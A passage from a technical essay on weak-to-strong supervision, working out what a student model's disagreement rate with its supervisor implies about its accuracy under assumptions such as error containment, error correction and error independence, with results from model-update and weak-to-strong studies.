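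With three or more possible answers, the student's accuracy can be as low as *a* − ε. This happens when the student loses ε of the items, corrects none of the supervisor's errors, and every remaining disagreement is a split error. Strict containment guarantees that the student is at least as accurate as its supervisor, but any positive ε removes this guarantee.

| Lost items, at most | Right answers, two options | Right answers, four options |
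|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 700 to 900 |
| 20 | 860 to 900 | 680 to 900 |
| 50 | 800 to 900 | 650 to 900 |
| 100 | 700 to 900 | 600 to 900 |
| 200 | 500 to 900 | 500 to 900 |

A known same-wrong rate can bring the certificate back for questions with more answers, but it leaves less room for losses. Both parties are wrong on 1 − *a* − *v* of the questions and split on a share 1 − *m* of these. Adding those split errors to the lost and corrected items must give *d*. At the break-even point *u* and *v* are equal, and solving for *u* gives

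*u* = (*d* − (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*))/(1 + *m*)

With *m* = 0.5, the student in the example stays ahead only if it loses fewer than about 33 questions, compared with 100 on a yes/no test.

On a yes/no test, assuming that the student is usually right when the two disagree is the same as assuming that it is more accurate than the supervisor. Each disagreement is either lost or corrected, so a student that is right in more than half of them has corrected more items than it has lost. This assumption may sound weaker than a cap on losses, but it already contains the conclusion. Assuming that ε is below *d*/2 is circular in the same way if the only reason for it is a belief that the student is better, so the cap has to come from evidence about lost items.

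When questions have more than two possible answers, saying that a student is right in most disagreements with its supervisor is a stronger claim than saying it is more accurate, because both can be wrong when they disagree. If they disagree on 200 questions, and the student is right on 80, the supervisor on 40 and neither on the other 80, the student is right in less than half of the disagreements but still answers 40 more questions correctly than the supervisor.

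### One scale of difficulty

Containment would follow if a single ranking of questions by difficulty applied to everyone, so that each test taker answered every question correctly up to some point and missed every question beyond it. The better of two test takers would then get everything right that the other did. Social scientists call such a set of questions a Guttman scale, after Louis Guttman.

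We cannot tell from the scale alone whether the student or the supervisor is better. On a yes/no test, either the student is better and every disagreement corrects a supervisor error, or the supervisor is better and every disagreement is a student error. In the running example, the student therefore gets either 900 or 500 questions right. To choose 900, the observer must already know that the student is better. Knowing the true answer to one question on which they disagree would settle this, which shows how much the scale assumes. With four answer choices, the scale doesn't narrow the interval, because split errors make every total from 500 to 900 possible again.

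Guessing can break containment even if knowledge follows a scale, so that the student knows everything the supervisor knows. Suppose the supervisor knows the answers to 400 yes/no questions and guesses the other 600, so that it is right on about 700. The student knows those 400 answers and 200 more, guesses the remaining 400, and is right on about 800. Of the 400 questions that both guess, the supervisor will be right and the student wrong on about 100. The two disagree on about 300 questions in total, so under containment the student would be right on those 300 as well as the supervisor's 700, a perfect score. They would disagree on about 300 however much more the student knew, because each of the supervisor's 600 guesses has an even chance of differing from the student's answer.

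When a better model replaces a weaker one, we can check whether it keeps the weaker model's right answers. Yan and colleagues compared many pairs of image classifiers and found some lost items, which they call negative flips, in every pair. Even when the much more accurate ResNet-152 replaced AlexNet, an early network, 3% of all images were ones that AlexNet had classified correctly and ResNet-152 got wrong.

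Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same in language tasks. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, and then replaced it with retrained copies, a larger version or related models. In their main comparison across four tasks, accuracy rose by 1.4 points on average, but in every case at least 1.98% of the answers went from right to wrong. In one task, the model had to decide whether or not two questions mean the same thing. The larger BERT raised accuracy on this task from 90.76% to 91.11%, but 2.82% of the answers went from right to wrong, so 3.17% must have gone from wrong to right. The two models therefore disagreed on 5.99% of the answers. Under containment, all of those disagreements would have been corrections, and the larger model's accuracy would have been 96.75%.

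Updating a parser, which turns sentences into structured representations, also introduces errors on cases the old parser handled correctly. In *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022) found that such cases made up between 10% and 29% of a new parser's errors, depending on the update and the unit they scored. The share would be zero if the new parser erred only where the old one did.

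More recent language models are a harder test. Sheng and Lu studied five updates between models with seven to nine billion parameters, on six benchmarks. The table gives their results for 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. All figures are shares of these questions, and the share of corrected items is calculated from the identity for *s*.

| Update | Old model right | Lost | Corrected | New model right |
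|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 41.5% | 12.2% | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 31.7% | 9.2% | 8.6% | 31.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 27.5% | 7.8% | 9.6% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 33.3% | 9.1% | 17.3% | 41.5% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | 29.3% | 7.2% | 21.4% | 43.5% |

Llama 3.1 lost more questions than it corrected, so even the conclusion that the newer model is no worse would have been false. In the other four updates, the new model was more accurate, but it lost about three to nine questions for every ten it corrected.

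Some of these losses probably occurred because the old model had guessed correctly by luck and the new model did not. The models had to choose an option without reasoning first, and they are far weaker than today's best. The losses were smaller when the old model was good at the task. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 answered 1,196 correctly, and Qwen3 got only 31 of those (2.6%) wrong. Still, after every update, the new model got some items wrong on every benchmark that the old model had answered correctly.

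The losses also varied too much between tasks for a cap measured on one task to hold on another. Qwen3 lost 2.6% of its predecessor's right answers on GSM8K, 29.3% on MMLU-Pro and 41.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The Mistral update lost 55.2% on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. In the running example, the student breaks even when it loses 100 items, or 14.3% of the supervisor's right answers.

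A looser version of the scale might still help. If students lost only the questions that were nearly too hard for the supervisor, an observer could set those aside and trust containment on the rest. Sheng and Lu tested this idea on questions the old model had answered correctly, using its low confidence as a sign of difficulty. They calculated how often the old model was less confident on a randomly chosen question that the new model lost than on one it kept, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The scores were 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro, but 0.54 to 0.68 on GSM8K and 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval, a small set of programming tasks. Setting aside the hard questions would remove many of the losses on multiple-choice tests but few of those in code.

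A classifier divides its inputs into regions, one for each label, and an input's margin is its distance from the nearest boundary. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), small margins make right answers more likely to become wrong, because a slight shift of a boundary can change even a confident answer.

### Training against lost items

A developer could train a student to keep the supervisor's right answers. Xie and colleagues posed this as a constrained optimisation problem, minimising the new model's training loss while keeping the rate of lost items at zero, or below a constant. In our notation these constraints are *u* = 0 and *u* ≤ ε.

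Neither constraint is easy to impose directly, because the rate of lost items changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Xie and colleagues instead used a penalty that pulls the new model's output probabilities towards the old model's on the training examples that the new model is currently losing. Averaged over seven tasks, the penalty reduced lost items from 4.31% to 2.99% of questions when the new model was a retrained copy, and from 4.57% to 2.91% when it was larger. On two of the tasks, however, it increased the retrained copy's lost items, from 3.56% to 4.32% and from 2.35% to 2.47%.

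Yan and colleagues used a similar penalty that gives extra weight to images the old network classified correctly. It cut lost items from 6.44% to 2.35% at almost the same overall accuracy. Averaging the outputs of several networks for both the old and the new classifier reduced lost items to 1.70%. These reductions are large enough to give a useful ε to an observer who could count on them, but none of the methods eliminated lost items.

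The penalties also require the developer to know which of the old model's answers are right. A developer who has only the supervisor's labels can penalise the student for disagreeing with any of them, but this discourages the student from correcting the supervisor's errors as well as from making new ones. At the extreme, the student becomes an exact copy of the supervisor, so its accuracy doesn't improve on the supervisor's.

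Cai and colleagues found a method that chooses between outputs without the true answers. The new parser proposes several analyses of a sentence, and the old parser picks the one it rates highest. This reduced lost items more than the penalties or averaging did and made the new parser more accurate. A supervisor could rank a student's candidate answers in the same way, but counting the items the student still lost would require true answers.

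With some true answers available, it is possible to cap how many right answers are lost and largely keep to that cap. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, took a model that answers questions about images and trained it on 677 questions with true answers. On 5,626 test items, training corrected 57 of the model's mistakes but lost 29 of its right answers. Zhang then added a filter that replaces doubtful answers with "none of the above", and set its threshold on a separate labelled set to lose right answers on at most 0.5% of the items there. On the test items, it lost 8, or 0.14%. A stricter threshold, which allowed no losses on the labelled set, also lost none on the test items.

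The strict version did not avoid losing right answers on every model. When Zhang applied it to two models without the extra training, it lost 2 and 4 right answers on the test items. The filter also cannot correct a wrong answer on ordinary questions, where one of the listed answers is right, because it can only replace an answer with "none of the above". On those questions *v* is therefore zero, and the filtered model can never beat the unfiltered one. Someone with a labelled set that represents the present questions could also grade the student on it directly.

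### Weak-to-strong students

A student in a weak-to-strong experiment learns from its supervisor's answers, whereas a new version of a model does not usually learn from the old version's. This makes the student more likely to keep the supervisor's right answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the extent to which students keep them. They paired four supervisors of roughly one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, and trained all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks, each with two possible answers.

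They followed the set-up of Burns and colleagues, including the comparison with strong models trained on true answers. The training method also reinforced the student's own confident predictions. Average accuracies on new questions were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before weak-to-strong training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
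| Strong model trained on true answers | 86.3% |
| Supervisor or strong model trained on true answers, whichever is right | 89.2% |

The last row already contradicts a single scale of difficulty, on which the stronger model would get right every question the supervisor got right. The strong model trained on true answers was right on 86.3% of questions, and the supervisor was right on another 2.9%, which the strong model got wrong.

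Goel and colleagues then divided the questions into four groups by whether the supervisor and the strong model trained on true answers each got the question right, and measured the student's accuracy in each group. The group sizes in this table follow from the average accuracies above.

| Supervisor | Strong model trained on true answers | Size of group | Student right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 76.3% | 97.2% |
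| right | wrong | 2.9% | 42.2% |
| wrong | right | 10.0% | 71.9% |
| wrong | wrong | 10.8% | 12.2% |

Containment would require the student to score 100% in the first two rows. Where the supervisor was right and the strong model was wrong, the student got more than half of the questions wrong. Goel and colleagues read the 42.2% it got right as a success, because the student learned things from the supervisor that the strong model had not learned from true answers. That reading is correct, but the student's errors on these questions still rule out containment.

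Multiplying the group sizes by the student's error rates gives estimated losses of 2.1% of all questions from the first group and 1.7% from the second, or 3.8% in total. The second group, in which the student did so badly, accounts for less than half of the losses because it is small. The corrected items come to about 8.5% of all questions. These estimates are rough because group sizes differ between tasks. They imply a student accuracy of 83.9%, whereas the measured average was 82.5%.

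On these figures the disagreement rate is about 12.3%, and an observer who assumed containment would put the student's accuracy at 91.5%. That is nine points above the measured value, an error larger than the student's actual lead of 3.3 points over its supervisor. The relaxed assumption works much better. If the observer knew that the supervisor was right and the student wrong on at most 5% of the questions, the range for the student's accuracy would be 81.5% to 91.5%, entirely above the supervisor's 79.2%. A cap of 7% would be too loose to show that the student was more accurate than its supervisor.

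Part of the loss may be due to chance in training. When Goel and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on a different random half of the true answers, about 10% of the predictions changed. If the two versions are equally accurate, half of those changes are losses, or about 5% of all questions. Containment can therefore fail between two training runs of the same model, even if they don't differ in ability.

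A check on the training questions would give too favourable a picture, because the student was right on 59% of the training questions that only the supervisor got right, compared with 42.2% of such questions among new ones. The choice of experiments may also have raised the averages, since Goel and colleagues dropped three further supervisors because training on their labels had made the students worse on some tasks. Burns and colleagues also looked separately at questions the supervisor gets right, and the next section uses their results.

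### When the supervisor is a person

When a person supervises an AI model, a lost item is a question that the person gets right and the model gets wrong. Researchers have built tests from such questions, including *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 short-answer questions about images. Its tasks, such as reading text, counting and tracking objects, were chosen because ordinary people can solve them reliably without specialist knowledge. Current models showed consistent weaknesses on them. A person who supervised a model on these questions could not assume that the model would err only where they did.

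Using a different model would not necessarily help. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models on 522 tasks that call for intuitive visual reasoning, such as judging whether an object fits into a space. Of 8,573 failed first attempts, 53% came from misperceiving the image, 41% from failing to infer something it did not show directly, and 5% from faulty abstract reasoning. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason.

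The problem also occurs outside images. *BrainBench* (2026) has 100 common-sense questions meant to be trivial for people. Eight Claude and GPT models answered them repeatedly, and all eight got the same three questions wrong every time and the same ten right every time. If people find those three easy, each model gets at least 3% of the test wrong where a human supervisor would get it right. That people find them easy is an assumption, because *BrainBench* did not measure how well people do.

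Tests like these can show that containment is false for human supervisors, but they cannot give a value for ε. Their designers look for questions that people find easy and models find hard, so lost items are much more common in them than in ordinary work. A model might fail many of these questions and still get very few items wrong that a human supervisor gets right in a task such as code review. The wide variation between tasks in the model updates is also a reason not to guess ε.

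## Students that correct at least half of the supervisor's errors

Error containment restricts what the student does on questions the supervisor gets right. Xu and colleagues make an assumption about the other questions instead. Where the supervisor is wrong, they assume, the student gives the true answer at least as often as any particular wrong one. It follows that the student's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the supervisor:

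*s* ≥ 1 − *d*

The student and supervisor agree on the questions both get right and on the shared errors, where the student repeats the supervisor's wrong answer. The student's correct answers are the questions both get right plus the corrected items, where only the student is right. The difference between *s* and 1 − *d* is therefore the share of corrected items minus the share of shared errors. By assumption, when the supervisor is wrong, the student repeats its answer no more often than it gives the true one. There are then at least as many corrected items as shared errors, so *s* is at least 1 − *d*.

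The proof needs the assumption to hold for the supervisor's own wrong answer, which changes from question to question. It is not enough for the student to give the true answer more often than it wrongly gives any fixed option, such as A or B. Suppose a supervisor gets 300 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong and spreads its wrong answers evenly over the options. The student keeps the 700 right answers, corrects 120 errors and copies the other 180. On the 300 questions the supervisor gets wrong, the student gives the true answer 120 times and wrongly gives each option only 45 times. But it agrees with the supervisor on 880 questions and is right on only 820.

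Xu and colleagues call the assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it. This is true when the guesser has not seen the supervisor's answers, but training a student to reproduce those answers favors the supervisor's wrong answers over other wrong answers. For yes/no questions, the assumption means that the student corrects at least half of the supervisor's errors, which a good imitator will not do. An exact copy of the supervisor corrects none of them, but because it always agrees with the supervisor, the bound would put its accuracy at 100%.

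### Comparing a model with human annotators

Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether a model is more accurate than the people who label data. They apply the bound by treating the combined label of several annotators, such as a majority vote, as the supervisor. They do not know the annotators' accuracy, so they also need an upper limit on it.

For this they assume that annotators' correctness is positively correlated: when one annotator is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. This is plausible if the same questions are easy for everyone. Two annotators who are both right agree, so their agreement rate is at least the share of questions both get right. By the assumption, that share is at least the product of their two accuracies. Averaging over all pairs gives

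average annotator accuracy ≤ √(mean pairwise agreement)

If annotators agree on 81% of questions on average, their average accuracy is at most 90%.

The mean in this formula includes each annotator paired with themselves, which always counts as agreement and raises the limit. Xu and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower figure without these pairs. It approaches the proved limit as the number of annotators grows, but it can be too low when there are few. For example, a perfect annotator and one who flips a coin agree on half of all yes/no questions, so the lower figure is the square root of 0.5, or 0.71, which is below their average accuracy of 0.75. This problem doesn't arise if the annotators are equally accurate, which is roughly the case when each question goes to random members of one pool.

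A model passes if its agreement with the combined labels, *L*, exceeds the annotators' limit, *U*. Both numbers come from a sample of *N* questions, so Xu and colleagues add a margin for sampling error, using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. They pick two allowances, *t*₁ and *t*₂, that make the bounds just meet:

*L* − *t*₁ = √(*U*² + *t*₂)

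The model is then more accurate than the average annotator with a confidence of at least 1 − exp(−2*Nt*₁²) − exp(−2*Nt*₂²). Many pairs of allowances satisfy the equation, and a numerical search finds one that gives a high confidence.

They tested the assumptions on two tasks with known answers: naming the most common colour and naming the most common shape in a picture of 20 to 40 objects. Ten crowd workers labelled 100 pictures for each task. Annotators answered 83.6% of the colour questions correctly, and 85.0% of those that another annotator got right. For shapes the figures were 54.2% and 58.6%, so annotators' correctness was positively correlated on both tasks.

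Xu and colleagues also trained a weaker and a stronger image model for each task. Where the annotators' combined answer was wrong, both colour models were always right, the weaker shape model was right 57.9% of the time and the stronger one 89.5%. The assumption therefore held, but the shape figures match 11 and 17 out of 19 pictures, which is a small sample. More importantly, the models learned from separately generated pictures and not from the annotators' answers, so they could not pick up the annotators' mistakes the way a student in a weak-to-strong experiment can pick up its supervisor's.

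They then applied the method to published results on two language tasks without known answers. The first task is to judge whether a text is positive or negative, and it has 1,821 test items with three annotators each. The second is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it has 10,000 items with five annotators each.

| Task and model | Agreement with combined labels | Annotators' limit, lower figure | Annotators' limit, proved | Confidence |
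|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT-large | 0.949 | 0.939 | 0.960 | below 0 |
| Sentiment, StructBERT | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.960 | 0.62 |
| Inference, pretrained Transformer | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.904 | 0.93 |
| Inference, SemBERT | 0.919 | 0.879 | 0.904 | 0.9999 |

The confidence scores use the lower figure for the annotators' limit. If the proved limit replaces it in the formula, only SemBERT's score stays positive, falling to about 0.7. No model passed on a five-answer version of the sentiment task, where the best model agreed with the combined labels on 59.1% of items, against a limit of 66.0%.

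None of these scores accounts for the risk that the main assumption is false. The models had learned from human labels, and a model that had learned to reproduce the annotators' shared mistakes would have scored higher. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true answers to check the assumptions, which they say could fail if, for example, annotators collude.

### What the supervisor's accuracy adds

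In the running example, the supervisor makes 300 mistakes, and we assume the student corrects at least 150 of them. Then the supervisor is right and the student wrong on at most 50 of the 200 disagreements, so the student is right on at least 700 − 50 + 150 = 800 questions. If all the disagreements are corrections, it is right on 900. The assumption narrows the range for the student's accuracy from 0.5–0.9 to 0.8–0.9, so the student must be more accurate than its supervisor, whose accuracy is 0.7.

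More generally, for *d* between (1 − *a*)/2 and 1 − *a*, the sharp bounds are

1 − *d* ≤ *s* ≤ *a* + *d*

The lower end is Xu and colleagues' bound, so knowing *a* does not raise it. Knowing *a* gives an upper end, a number to compare the student with, and a way to detect when the assumption is false.

Suppose the student disagrees with the same supervisor on only 100 questions. It can have corrected at most 100 mistakes, fewer than the 150 the assumption requires, so the assumption is false. An observer who did not know *a* could not tell this, and would calculate from the bare bound that the student's accuracy is at least 0.9, although *a* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.1 allow no more than 0.8. Whenever the disagreement rate is below (1 − *a*)/2, the lower end of the interval is above the upper end.

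When *d* reaches 1 − *a*, the lower end of the range for the student's accuracy falls to *a*, so the assumption no longer guarantees that the student is more accurate than the supervisor. For a supervisor who is right at least half the time, the assumption therefore gives this guarantee exactly when *d* is at least (1 − *a*)/2 and less than 1 − *a*. With *a* = 0.7, that means 150 to 299 disagreements in 1,000.

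| Disagreements | Right answers, no assumption | Right answers, at least half of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 to 800 | assumption false |
| 150 | 550 to 850 | 850 |
| 200 | 500 to 900 | 800 to 900 |
| 250 | 450 to 950 | 750 to 950 |
| 300 | 400 to 1,000 | 700 to 1,000 |
| 400 | 300 to 900 | 600 to 900 |

A flawless student disagrees with the supervisor on 300 questions and just misses the certificate, because the observer cannot rule out 150 corrections and 150 losses, which would leave the student no more accurate than the supervisor. In a worked example from Xu and colleagues, the supervisor is also right 70% of the time. The student is right on 80% of the questions the supervisor gets right and on 60% of the others, so its accuracy is 74%. This student corrects more than half of the supervisor's errors and is more accurate than the supervisor, but because the two disagree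 on 32% of questions, its guaranteed accuracy is only 68%.

These intervals stay the same when there are more than two possible answers, as long as *d* is at most 1 − *a*. Split errors let the student correct fewer than half of the mistakes, but each one also uses up a disagreement that could have been a loss, so the worst case has no split errors. This is an advantage over error containment, which does not certify a student on four-option questions.

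If a student corrects at least half of its supervisor's errors, the supervisor's accuracy *a* must be at least 1 − 2*d*, where *d* is the rate at which the two disagree. StructBERT differed from the combined sentiment labels on 2.9% of items, so the assumption can hold there only if those labels are at least 94.2% accurate. An audit that found them less accurate would refute it.

### Correcting a smaller or larger fraction

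There is nothing special about one half. If the student corrects at least a fraction *c* of the supervisor's errors, then *v* is at least *c*(1 − *a*), and

*s* ≥ *a* − *d* + 2*c*(1 − *a*)

The student is certified if *d* is below 2*c*(1 − *a*), but if *d* is also below *c*(1 − *a*), the assumption that the student corrects at least a fraction *c* of the supervisor's errors is false. On a yes/no test, the accuracy of a student that corrects exactly the fraction *c* equals the right-hand side of the bound.

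| Errors corrected, at least | Right answers with 200 disagreements |
|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 500 to 900 |
| 50 of 300 | 600 to 900 |
| 100 of 300 | 700 to 900 |
| 150 of 300 | 800 to 900 |
| 200 of 300 | 900 |

A student that corrects one third of its supervisor's errors is as accurate as the supervisor, and one that corrects fewer is less accurate. This break-even point is equivalent to the limit of 100 lost items in the previous section, because with 200 disagreements on a yes/no test, the number of corrected errors determines the number of lost items. Evidence that a student copies most of its supervisor's mistakes can therefore count against it as firmly as evidence of corrections counts in its favour. As with the cap on losses, choosing *c* just large enough to reach the desired verdict would be circular, so its value has to come from observing students.

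### High agreement as a certificate and as a symptom

Burns and colleagues took agreement above the supervisor's accuracy as a sign that students were copying errors. Xu and colleagues' bound guarantees that a student is better than its supervisor under the same condition, 1 − *d* > *a*.

The two readings are compatible. With 200 disagreements, any student repeats at least 100 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes. A student that corrects at least half of the mistakes repeats at most 150 and is still more accurate than the supervisor. Without that assumption, a student may repeat nearly all of them. The two yes/no students in this table agree with the supervisor equally often.

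| | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement overall | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement where the supervisor is right | 93% | 74% |
| Agreement where the supervisor is wrong | 50% | 93% |
| Corrected items | 150 | 20 |
| Lost items | 50 | 180 |
| Right answers | 800 | 540 |

Separating the questions by whether the supervisor is right distinguishes the two students, but this requires knowing the true answers. Burns and colleagues, who had the true answers, found that as students grew larger, their agreement with the supervisor fell especially strongly on questions the supervisor got wrong. This surprised them, because a larger model has more capacity to fit the labels it is trained on. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least when the training data are limited.

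Adding a confidence loss to training also reduced the copying directly. This term rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where these contradict the supervisor's labels. It lowered agreement significantly, mainly because the students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median performance gap recovered on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%.

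In a handful of the settings where the confidence loss worked best, the student's agreement with its training labels fell below its accuracy. By the identity behind Xu and colleagues' bound, this happens exactly when the student corrects more of the supervisor's errors than it repeats. If it happened in only a handful of settings, most students trained with the loss probably repeated at least as many errors as they corrected. The assumption that students correct at least half of the errors would then have failed, or at best held with equality, for most of these students. It is even less likely to have held for students trained without the loss.

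The student's accuracy also depends on how long it trains. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the training examples once. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment recovered 15 percentage points more of the performance gap than training to the end, but finding that moment requires true answers. As a student overfits in this way, it agrees more with its supervisor's labels, so the bare bound 1 − *d* can rise while the student's accuracy *s* falls.

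### Later measurements of copied errors

The experiments of Goel and colleagues allow a more exact test. Their students corrected 71.9% of the supervisors' errors that the strong model trained on true answers avoided, but only about 37% to 41% of all the supervisors' errors, depending on which reported average the calculation uses. The assumption therefore failed on average, even though the training included a confidence term.

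The disagreement rate would not have revealed this. It was about 12.3%, and the assumption implies that a student is more accurate than its supervisor when the rate is between 10.4% and 20.8%. An observer would have concluded correctly that the students were more accurate, but would have put their accuracy at 87.7% or more. The measured average was 82.5%, and even the strong models trained on true answers reached only 86.3%. Assuming that students correct at least a third of the errors would have given an interval of 80.8% to 91.5%, which contains the measured average and lies above the supervisors' 79.2%.

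The research group EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with a supervisor of half a billion parameters and a student of eight billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that had room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of them, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. These accuracy results do not show how many of the supervisor's errors the student copied. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) again found that strong students overfit to wrong labels, this time in mathematics. Filtering out the wrong labels could also lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weaker on hard ones.

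Whether a student picks up an error can depend more on the training objective than on the size of either model. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end a list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs, a mistake their students almost never made. The teachers were larger than the students, so this was not weak-to-strong training. In both main methods, the student wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word).

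One method, forward KL, pushed the student towards the teacher's choices at each point and raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps. The other, reverse KL, adjusts each choice in proportion to how likely the student already is to make it, and it raised the rate by less than 0.05 points. But when a Qwen3 student already made the mistake in as little as 0.11% of its outputs, reverse KL raised its error rate to at least half the teacher's in the same number of steps. With five times as much training, reverse KL also taught the mistake to three of eight Qwen3 students that had started without it.

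Results in speech recognition are similar. *Pseudo-labels* are transcripts produced by a model, and they may contain wrong words. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the student on every word, including the wrong ones. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) instead used the transcripts only to score the student's own attempts, so training could reinforce a wrong word only if the student produced it. Fine-tuning before scoring lost much of the benefit, because the student had already learned the errors and repeated them in nearly all its attempts. A value of *c* measured under one training method is therefore a poor guide to its value under another.

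The student's accuracy also depends on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes, not just how many. Li and Cai give an example with numerical answers where the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two worlds. The student's error is 3 in the first world and 6 in the second, because in the second the student can represent the supervisors' larger errors and so inherits them.

The decline in copying among larger students may not continue when the supervisors are people. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they learn from human text as current models do. The strong models in their experiments had no comparable training in predicting weak models' answers.

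## Independent errors and errors of known correlation

Error containment and the one-half assumption both tie the student's errors to the supervisor's. Many methods for judging labellers without true answers assume instead that, once the true answer is fixed, one labeller's mistakes give no information about another's. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, the best known of these, estimates each labeller's error rates from the pattern of agreement among labellers.

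For a student and a supervisor, independence means that the student is wrong equally often on the questions the supervisor gets right and on those it gets wrong. The share of questions both get wrong is then the product of their error rates, (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*). On a yes/no test they disagree when exactly one of them is right, so

*d* = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*s* = *a* + *s* − 2*as*

and solving for *s* gives

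*s* = (*a* − *d*)/(2*a* − 1)

The supervisor's accuracy and the disagreement rate now determine the student's accuracy. Suppose the supervisor is right on 700 of 1,000 questions and the student disagrees with it on 340. Then the student's accuracy is *s* = 0.36/0.4 = 0.9. The student is wrong on 70 of the 700 questions the supervisor gets right and right on 270 of the 300 the supervisor gets wrong, which accounts for the 340 disagreements.

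Dividing by 2*a* − 1 makes *s* sensitive to small errors. At *a* = 0.7, an error of 0.01 in *d* changes *s* by 0.025. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample, sampling error in *d* alone gives *s* a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points. At *a* = 0.55, the same error in *d* changes *s* by 0.1. At *a* = 0.5, the formula cannot determine *s*, because a supervisor that is right half the time disagrees with every independent student on half the questions.

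With three or more possible answers, the student and supervisor also agree on some questions that both get wrong. Their agreement rate is 1 − *d* = *as* + *m*(1 − *a*)(1 − *s*), where *m* is the same-wrong rate, and therefore

*s* = (1 − *d* − *m*(1 − *a*))/(*a* − *m*(1 − *a*))

With 340 disagreements, the student gets 900 answers right if *m* = 1 and 933 if *m* = 1/3. Under containment, the same change in *m* lowered the running example's student from 900 right answers to 700. The change matters much less here because an accurate student with independent errors gets few of the same questions wrong as its supervisor.

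### More disagreement, better or worse

A flawless student disagrees with its supervisor on exactly the questions the supervisor gets wrong, a share of 1 − *a*. If the student makes independent errors and the supervisor is right more than half of the time, most of those errors fall on questions the supervisor gets right and create new disagreements. The rest fall on questions the supervisor gets wrong, where they can remove a disagreement. Disagreement therefore rises as the student gets worse. On a yes/no test, if errors are independent and *a* is above one half, *d* must lie between 1 − *a* and *a*.

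In the running example, *a* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.2, so the errors can't be independent. If they were, the formula would give a student accuracy of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, which is above 1. Independence is also impossible with four answer options, because it requires *d* to be at least 1 − *a* = 0.3 for every value of *m*.

On a yes/no test, each additional disagreement with the supervisor means one more right answer for the student under containment, but 2.5 fewer under independence when the supervisor's accuracy *a* is 0.7.

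| Disagreements in 1,000 | Right answers under containment | Right answers under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | impossible |
| 200 | 900 | impossible |
| 300 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 340 | impossible | 900 |
| 420 | impossible | 700 |
| 500 | impossible | 500 |

The two assumptions fit the same data only at 300 disagreements, where the student makes no errors. A developer who sees disagreement rise from one student to the next cannot tell whether accuracy rose or fell without knowing how the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the student is more accurate than the supervisor when *d* is below 2*a*(1 − *a*), or 420 disagreements here.

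Differences in difficulty between questions are enough to make the two parties' errors dependent, even if neither has learned from the other. Suppose both parties answer 500 easy questions correctly. On another 500 hard questions, the supervisor gets 200 right and the student gets 400 right, with independent errors. Both are wrong on 60 questions, twice the 30 expected if their errors were independent across all 1,000, and they disagree on 280. The formula for independent errors would then give the student an accuracy of 1.05, when it is actually 0.9.

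The students that Burns and colleagues trained often fail the test as well, because their *d* was below 1 − *a*.

### Replacing independence with a correlation

A weaker assumption is that the errors are related to a known degree. The error correlation, *ρ*, is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the events "supervisor wrong" and "student wrong", each counted as 0 or 1. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the two are wrong on exactly the same questions. The share of questions both get wrong becomes

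(1 − *a*)(1 − *s*) + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*s*(1 − *s*))

Each additional question that both get wrong removes two disagreements on a yes/no test, so

*d* = *a* + *s* − 2*as* − 2*ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*s*(1 − *s*))

Positive correlation therefore lowers disagreement, so an observer who wrongly assumes independence will overestimate the student's accuracy. The next table shows the correlation each student accuracy would require in the running example.

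| Student right on | Lost items | Corrected items | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 0 | 0.655 |
| 600 | 150 | 50 | 0.579 |
| 700 | 100 | 100 | 0.524 |
| about 735 | 82 | 118 | 0.509 |
| 800 | 50 | 150 | 0.491 |
| about 833 | 33 | 167 | 0.488 |
| 900 | 0 | 200 | 0.509 |

The correlation falls until the student's accuracy reaches about 0.83 and then rises. It equals the overlap of errors beyond chance divided by a scale that depends on both accuracies. This excess overlap and the scale both shrink as this student improves, but beyond 0.83 the scale shrinks faster.

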